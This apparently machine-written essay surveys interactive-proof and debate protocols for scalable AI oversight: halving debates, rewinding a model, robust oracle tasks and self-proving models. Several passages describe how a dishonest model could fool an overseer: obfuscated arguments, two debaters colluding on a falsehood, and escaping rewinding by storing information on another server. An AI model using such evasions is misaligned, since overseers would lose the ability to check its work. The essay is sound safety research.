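On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any broken scheme and are not publishing their methods. They said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Two of those standards are based on structured LWE, so this is indirect reassurance about lattices. But the statement does not mention LWE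 or the collision-resistant hash functions that Kilian's protocol needs, and it covers only the attacks that these two companies have found.

### Two provers with opposed claims

In a debate, Alice argues that the answer is yes and Bob argues that it is no, before a judge who takes the verifier's place. Whichever debater is right must have a strategy that wins with probability at least, say, 2/3, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Debate therefore needs no cryptographic assumption, but it offers no protection if both debaters are dishonest. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen and colleagues, debate assumes that both debaters have a reason to debate properly, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful.

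An opponent makes computations with limited memory much easier to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a protocol in which Alice sends the memory state halfway through a computation of T steps. Bob, who has run the program himself, says which half is wrong, and the debate continues with only that half. After about log T rounds, a single step is left for the judge to check. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half is false in every round, so Bob can follow the error down to a single faulty step. He can't lead the judge to a faulty step when her claim is true and she sends the true states, because every step is then correct.

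A single prover has to defend both halves, which is why the protocols for small memory need batch proofs. In the debate, the judge reads only about log T memory states, so its running time is proportional to S·log T for S memory cells. With a million cells and T = 2^60, that is about 60 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The S² factor in the single-prover protocols would be 10^12. The honest debaters each need about T·log T steps, compared with T for the computation itself.

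Every problem that a single algorithm can solve in polynomial time and near-linear memory therefore has a debate with a near-linear judge, even in the strict sense. Goldreich lists the same improvement for one prover, from S² to S, as an open problem. The debate still doesn't cover all of P, because if the algorithm needs n² memory cells, the judge needs at least n² steps.

Some dependence on memory is unavoidable if the judge reads the whole debate. The search through all conversations changes only where Bob chooses, taking the minimum there instead of the maximum. Suppose Alice sends a bit a, Bob replies with a bit b, and the judge then tosses a coin.

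- If a = 0, Alice wins half the time when b = 0 and always when b = 1. Bob chooses b = 0, so this half of the tree has value 1/2.
- If a = 1, Alice always wins when b = 0 and never when b = 1. Bob chooses b = 1, so this half has value 0.

Alice's best choice is a = 0, and the value of the whole tree is 1/2. Taking a minimum doesn't magnify rounding errors, so even with a second prover who sees every message, the search fits into about v log v memory cells for a judge who takes v steps. If every problem in P had a near-linear judge of this kind, P ≠ PSPACE would again follow.

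### A judge who reads only part of the debate

The limit disappears if the debaters may write much more than the judge reads. Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit for the whole computation. If her answer is wrong, at least one of these values doesn't follow from the gate's inputs, or the output gate's value contradicts her answer. Bob names such a gate and the judge checks it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to read. For a circuit with 2^40 gates, the judge reads 40 bits to identify the gate, one for its value and two for its inputs, or 43 in all.

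Bob can find even a single wrong gate because he does the whole computation himself, so Alice doesn't need to encode her record as she would in a PCP.

The 2023 paper proves the corresponding theorem for running time. For an ordinary computation of T steps, the judge needs time proportional to log T, and the honest debaters again need about T·log T. (If the computation can query an outside source, such as a person, the judge's time also grows in proportion to the length of a query.) The theorem covers all of P. The tree search still gives the right value, but Alice now writes about T bits, so each branch has about T forks and the search needs about T memory cells.

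As with a PCP, Alice must not be able to change her record after Bob has spoken. If no trusted party can store the record, she can send hashes instead. In the halving protocol, for example, she can replace each memory state with the root of a hash tree and open only the few cells that the last step uses. The judge then reads very little, but the guarantee is only computational.

The 2023 paper also lets the judge and the debaters question independent copies of Alice and Bob that cannot communicate. A copy that answers a question about one gate doesn't know what the others have been asked, so the copies act as separated provers, and the tree search fails for the same reason as before. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano showed in 2020 that private questioning extends debate to all of NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Private questioning isn't necessary for P, because the protocol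 with a written record doesn't use it and works even if both debaters see everything.

The minimum number of bits a judge must read is almost settled. If an answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log n bits, and letting the judge toss coins lowers this bound by at most about three bits. For a million-bit input, the judge must therefore read at least about 20 bits, and 63 are enough if the problem has a circuit with n³ gates. Closing the gap may be difficult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if some problem in NP required the judge to read log n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates, whereas the best lower bound they cite for such a problem is about 5n.

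## What a negative answer would mean for overseeing AI

Suppose developers train an AI model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and list the laws the company has broken. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* to explain the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people, or a weaker model they trust, can supervise a model whose work they cannot afford to repeat. During training, someone has to tell the model whether its answers are right, and paying an expert to read all the records each time would cost far too much.

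One idea is to treat the model as a prover and the overseer as a verifier. The model does the long computation, and the overseer accepts the result only if the model passes the protocol's checks. Statistical soundness holds against every prover, so the overseer doesn't need to know how capable the model is or whether it is trying to deceive anyone.

### What a no would rule out

If the answer to the open question is no, this idea fails for some problem in P. In any protocol for that problem with a single model and an overseer that runs in near-linear time, either some prover can get the overseer to accept a false answer too often, or every polynomial-time prover fails to prove some true answers. Training can't change this, because it only selects a strategy for the prover, and the result above covers all strategies.

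For a problem with no doubly efficient interactive proof, developers would have to compromise, such as by accepting a slower overseer, protecting only against cheaters with limited computing power, using more than one prover, or using a protocol that fails on some inputs.

A negative answer would mean that some polynomial-time problem has no doubly efficient interactive proof, but people overseeing AI might not care about that problem. The obvious candidates are the problems of running an arbitrary program for n^k steps, and an impossibility proof might well produce something more artificial, like the program in the space hierarchy theorem that is built only to give different answers from other programs. A negative answer would not affect the interactive proofs already known for linear programming, cliques or repeated squaring.

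A negative answer would also concern only worst-case inputs. Completeness requires the honest prover to succeed on every true claim, so a protocol that fails on one input in a billion does not count as a doubly efficient proof, though an overseer could still use it.

A negative answer would not rule out overseers that are slower than near-linear but still save a great deal of time. For n = 10^6, a computation of n³ steps takes about 32 years at a billion steps per second. An overseer that takes n^1.5 steps needs one second, and one that takes n^1.1 steps needs four milliseconds. If the answer is no only under the strict meaning of "near-linear", overseers with exponent 1.1 could still exist for all of P. If it is no under the looser meaning too, an exponent of 1.5 might still be possible. Even if no single exponent works for all of P, an overseer that takes √T steps for a T-step computation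 would check the n³-step computation in one second. Nobody knows how to build such overseers for arbitrary computations with one prover and statistical soundness.

### Provers with limits

Real models have limited computing power, so computational soundness may be enough. Arguments with near-linear verifiers cover all of P if the LWE problem is hard. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should rest on such assumptions. They cite the AI-discovered refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was still under review when they wrote, and a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem that assumes the refutation is correct. Much of today's public-key cryptography depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. The assumption is also somewhat circular, because the overseer needs protection when it doesn't know a model's abilities, but that protection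 relies on assuming the model can't solve certain problems.

Unlike most verifiers, developers also control the machine the prover runs on, so they can run two copies of a model with no connection between them. Guan and colleagues propose rewinding a single copy instead. The overseer saves the model's state during the conversation, asks a question, restores the saved state, and asks a different question. The second answer can't depend on the first question, because the state was saved before that question was asked.

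This solves the problem of a proof too long to store. The model computes the proof string but doesn't send it. To read each entry, the overseer restores the model to its state just after computing the string and asks for that entry. Each answer then depends only on the saved state and the position requested, so the possible answers form a fixed string, even if the model is trying to cheat.

Guan and colleagues show that any protocol for separated provers also works with one rewound prover, with the same chance of error. Separated provers cover all of P, so a rewound prover does too, whatever the answer to the open question. The reverse conversion, from one rewound prover to two separated provers, also works but increases the error. For a protocol with ten questions, an error of 1/3 becomes about 0.93, which the verifier would have to reduce by repetition.

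Rewinding fails if the model can store information anywhere that the overseer doesn't restore, such as a file on another server, and read it later. Rewinding also adds overhead, because every restoration copies the model's state.

### Judgments instead of steps

Human judgments take far longer than machine steps. A person who makes one judgment a minute, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, makes 120,000 a year. At that rate, the n^1.1 steps that take a machine four milliseconds would take 33 years. An overseer that runs in near-linear time can therefore still be useless if many of its steps are questions to a human expert. The open question about P doesn't cover this problem, because computations in P don't include human judgments.

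Theorists model the expert as an oracle, a black box that the computation can query but not inspect. An oracle can also stand for a large database such as the web. The usual protocols do not work with oracles because, at the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier has to evaluate a polynomial at random numbers such as 5 and 10. It can do this for an AND gate, whose polynomial is ab. But if the oracle is an expert who judges passages of a contract, numbered in binary, the expert cannot give a value for the digits 5 and 10, because every passage's digits are 0s and 1s.

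A result relativizes if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. Guan and colleagues explain that this is because nobody knows what capabilities future AI will have. The rule is reasonable for tasks that depend on human judgment but too strict for tasks with an exact mathematical specification, which need no oracle.

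### An impossibility that is already proved

For computations with an oracle, the single-prover question already has a negative answer. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove that, when the oracle's answers are random, for every time bound t some computation of about t steps has no protocol in which the verifier's number of queries grows more slowly than t. The theorem needs no unproved assumption and covers interactive protocols, even if soundness is only computational and the verifier may take any polynomial number of ordinary steps.

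A small example shows the idea behind the proof. The task is to decide whether an expert would answer yes to an even number of 1,000 questions. Suppose the number is even, and an honest model convinces an overseer who puts only ten of the questions to the expert. Then suppose a second expert gives the opposite answer to one question, chosen at random, and agrees with the first on all the others, so that the number of yes answers is odd.

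A dishonest model can claim that it is even. It only has to reverse one answer and then behave exactly as the honest model would with the first expert. The overseer sees the same conversation as before unless one of its ten questions is the changed one, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The overseer therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one. Limiting the cheater's computing power doesn't help, because cheating takes no more computation than being honest.

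The argument assumes that the overseer can't predict one answer from the others. Real experts are more consistent than a random oracle, so the theorem might not apply to a protocol that used the regularities in their judgments. But that protocol would have to rely on an assumption about those regularities or about the task.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues assume that the task is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, if 700 of 1,000 reviewers approve a document, a majority still approves after any 199 votes change, so this verdict is robust to errors in up to 19.9 per cent of the votes. If the task is instead to decide whether the number of approvals is even, a single wrong vote changes the output.

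Their simplest protocol is for computations in which no question depends on the answer to another. It has three steps.

1. The model carries out the whole computation and makes a list of all the questions and the expert's answers. The parties then run a proof of proximity for the claim that this list leads to the stated output. The overseer doesn't have the list, but at the end it knows which few entries it needs to see.
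2. The model sends those entries. The overseer puts the same questions to the expert and rejects if any answer differs.
3. The model uses the protocol for shallow circuits to prove that the computation really does ask those questions at those positions.

The last two steps ensure that the model can send only entries of the true list. If the stated output is wrong, the true list leads to a different output, and by robustness so does every list that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of the answers. Any list that leads to the stated output must therefore differ from the true list in more than a fraction ε of the answers, and the proof of proximity detects this. No one has to store the list for the overseer, because the input and the expert's judgments already determine every entry.

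When later questions depend on earlier answers, the overseer can't easily tell whether an entry contains the right question. Chen and colleagues handle this by sorting the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. The model first sends a checksum of each level's list, as in the protocols for small memory, and the parties then run one proof of proximity per level.

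If computational soundness is enough, the model can hash the whole list to a single root and use Kilian's protocol to prove that the hashed list leads to the stated output. The overseer then opens 2/ε random entries and asks the expert those questions. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most 14 per cent, and repeating the check reduces it further.

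The table lists the resources needed for a fixed chance of error, omitting logarithmic factors and factors that depend on question length or security level. The computation makes ℓ queries on d levels, and its circuit has depth D.

| Assumption | Soundness | Overseer's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, independent questions | statistical | n + εℓD + 1/ε | 1/ε | D |
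| ε-robust, questions on d levels | statistical | d(n + εℓD + 1/ε) | d/ε | dD |
| ε-robust, any questions | computational | n + 1/ε | 1/ε | constant |
| low-degree oracle | computational | n | 1 | logarithmic |

For a computation with a million independent judgments, depth 400 and ε = 1 per cent, one expert would need more than eight years to make all the judgments. With the first protocol, the expert makes about 100 judgments, which takes less than two hours, and the overseer's machine performs about five million steps, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

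Depth matters in both protocols with statistical soundness because they use the protocol for shallow circuits. For a long sequential computation, they reduce the number of judgments needed but not the machine time, so the open question about P remains even when the oracle is not an obstacle.

### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on every judgment being correct isn't worth much. Chen and colleagues also suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. For example, one could rephrase questions, or ask several people and take the majority view.

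But the paper's opening example is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. With 1,000 passages, changing a single judgment can change the verdict from good to bad. Suppose the procedure asks 101 people about each passage and follows the majority. Changing the verdict then takes 51 changed answers out of 101,000, or about one in 2,000, so the protocol would need about 2,000 judgments. That is twice as many as having one expert read every passage once. Asking more people makes the judgment of each passage more reliable, but the verdict depends on each passage as much as before.

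Under a looser standard, where a contract passes if fewer than 5 per cent of its passages are faulty, a flawless contract still passes when almost 5 per cent of the judgments are wrong. But the overseer then hardly needs the model, because it can estimate the share of faulty passages from a random sample. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of majority votes in general. A prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the judgments, or uses them to decide what to ask next. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks of this kind are robust.

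### A first experiment

With rewinding, checking robust computations takes much less work. In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, the overseer takes about n + m + 1/ε steps for an output of m bits and asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. Neither number depends on the depth, apart from logarithmic factors, and the guarantee is statistical. The overseer first has to read the circuit once, which takes time near-linear in the circuit's size, but it can reuse this work for every later input. It can skip this step for circuits with a short description.

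A test of the protocol used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guessed the digit from only six of an image's nonzero pixels. It was right for 59.4 per cent of random choices of pixels. Each computation determined whether the classifier guessed a given digit for a majority of up to 2^26 (about 67 million) such choices. The overseer needed a median of about 76 queries, however many choices there were, to keep the chance of error below one in a trillion.

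The number of queries stayed the same because the robustness did not change. Changing the majority typically required changing about 31 per cent of the votes, so if the claimed result was false, each random query had at least a 31 per cent chance of exposing a wrong answer. The chance that 77 queries all fail to expose one is at most 0.69^77, or about one in 2^41.

In computing time, the overseer was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million views, and at 67 million it took an eighth as long. This comparison disfavors the protocol because both methods looked up the classifier's answers in a table, so queries took little time. If every query took a minute of an expert's time, the protocol would save the overseer time with far fewer views. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

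This test measured the resources required, not usefulness. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images whose votes were robust, and an overseer could estimate a majority vote by sampling. All the provers in the test were honest, so the evidence for protection against cheating comes from the proof.

### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues' other assumption is about the oracle rather than the task. They assume that a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle. The oracle is then also defined at points between the ordinary questions, and a single query is enough.

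The model commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question to the oracle and F(i) should be the i-th answer. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that these questions and answers lead to the stated output. The overseer picks a random point u, asks the model for G(u) and F(u), and checks with one query that the oracle's answer to G(u) is F(u). For a million questions and an oracle of degree 1,000, a false F can agree with the true answers at no more than 10^9 points. The overseer chooses from 2^128 points, so it has practically no chance of picking one of these.

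A fixed database has such a polynomial, built the same way as the encoding of a circuit layer. But the random question almost never matches an actual entry, so someone the overseer trusts has to compute the answer from the whole database. A person's judgment has no known polynomial. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model can imitate, which would be closer to what overseers need.

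### Why others prefer a second model

Debate works with any oracle and needs neither assumption. In the task with 1,000 questions, Bob points to one false answer in Alice's list, and the overseer asks the expert only that question. In the contract task, Bob points to the faulty passage. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate for AI safety in 2018, proved that debates with a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. This result holds relative to every oracle, whereas IP = PSPACE fails relative to some.

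Chen and colleagues object that debate gains this power by assuming that one debater is truthful. Irving and colleagues had already noted that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true of every subject. If both models have learned the same falsehood, or gain from agreeing on it, neither will point out the error.

Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many plausible steps that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the error. This can happen when the models argue about questions that neither can fully work out. The theorems on debate with efficient provers exclude it by assuming that Bob can run the whole computation himself.

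A newer protocol called prover-estimator debate aims to avoid the problem, but it requires its own form of robustness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities fed into the computation do not change its result much. It also assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. UK AISI lists further open problems: the protocol drops the counterarguments of the original debate, and the proof that an honest prover succeeds requires it to estimate probabilities accurately.

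If the stability assumption fails, prover-estimator debate gives no answer, according to the safety case sketch. This makes it less useful but doesn't lead the overseer to accept a false claim. The single-prover protocols may accept a false claim if the task isn't robust, because their soundness depends on robustness. An overseer who uses them therefore has to know in advance that the task is robust.

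### Models that prove their answers

When a task has an exact specification, a model can be trained directly to prove its answers, without oracles. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer questions and convince a verifier, which people have written by hand and proved sound, that the answers are right.

Soundness holds for every input and every model, including models that know the verifier's program, but the model's success is measured only on average. A model is β-self-proving if, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, it produces an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β. If the verifier accepts false answers with probability at most s, at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers are right. For β = 0.95 and s = 0.01, that is 94 per cent.

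With a self-proving model, a user can check a particular answer by running the verifier on it. If the verifier rejects the proof, the user can ask again or try another model. A benchmark score of 94 per cent would give the same average, but it wouldn't help the user decide whether to trust that answer.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such models. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model interacts with the verifier and learns from the conversations that end in acceptance. The second method needs no honest prover to copy, but the model has to convince the verifier occasionally before it can learn. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used way of training language models, as an implementation of this second method.

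Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. Such answers have short proofs. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, for example, is 53. It divides both numbers, and 212 − 159 = 53, so every common divisor of the two must also divide 53 and can't be larger than 53.

Self-proving models need a problem that already has a proof system, so a negative answer would partly limit their use. For some problem in P, no proof system would have both a sound near-linear-time verifier and an efficient prover that succeeds on every input. But a self-proving model only needs to succeed on most of the inputs it receives, and a negative answer would not rule that out.

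### Why a yes would not be enough

Even if every problem in P had a doubly efficient proof, an overseer would still need an exact statement of what the model is supposed to compute. Chen and colleagues assume that the overseer has a full description of the computation and lacks only the power to carry it out. They list the harder case, where the overseer also lacks a description, as an open problem. The overseer usually lacks one when a model learns a task that nobody knows how to break down into steps.

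Developers can always specify one computation exactly, namely the arithmetic inside the model. A proof about it would show that a particular network produced a particular answer, but not that the answer is right. Such a proof is useful if someone might have tampered with the result.

The model must also be able to produce the proof. Even if an efficient honest prover exists, the trained model may not behave like one, and Amit and colleagues point out that classical proof systems give no guarantee for a prover that is almost honest. A circuit with 400 layers may need about 8,000 rounds. A model that gets each message right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete them all without a mistake only about once in 3,000 attempts.

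The model could avoid such slips by having ordinary software compute the messages, but the software has to carry out the specified computation. If the model reached its answer by a shortcut, such as recognizing a familiar pattern, it would now have to do all the work it had skipped. That can be infeasible even if the computation runs in polynomial time. For n = 1,000, a computation of n^10 steps would take more than 30,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second.
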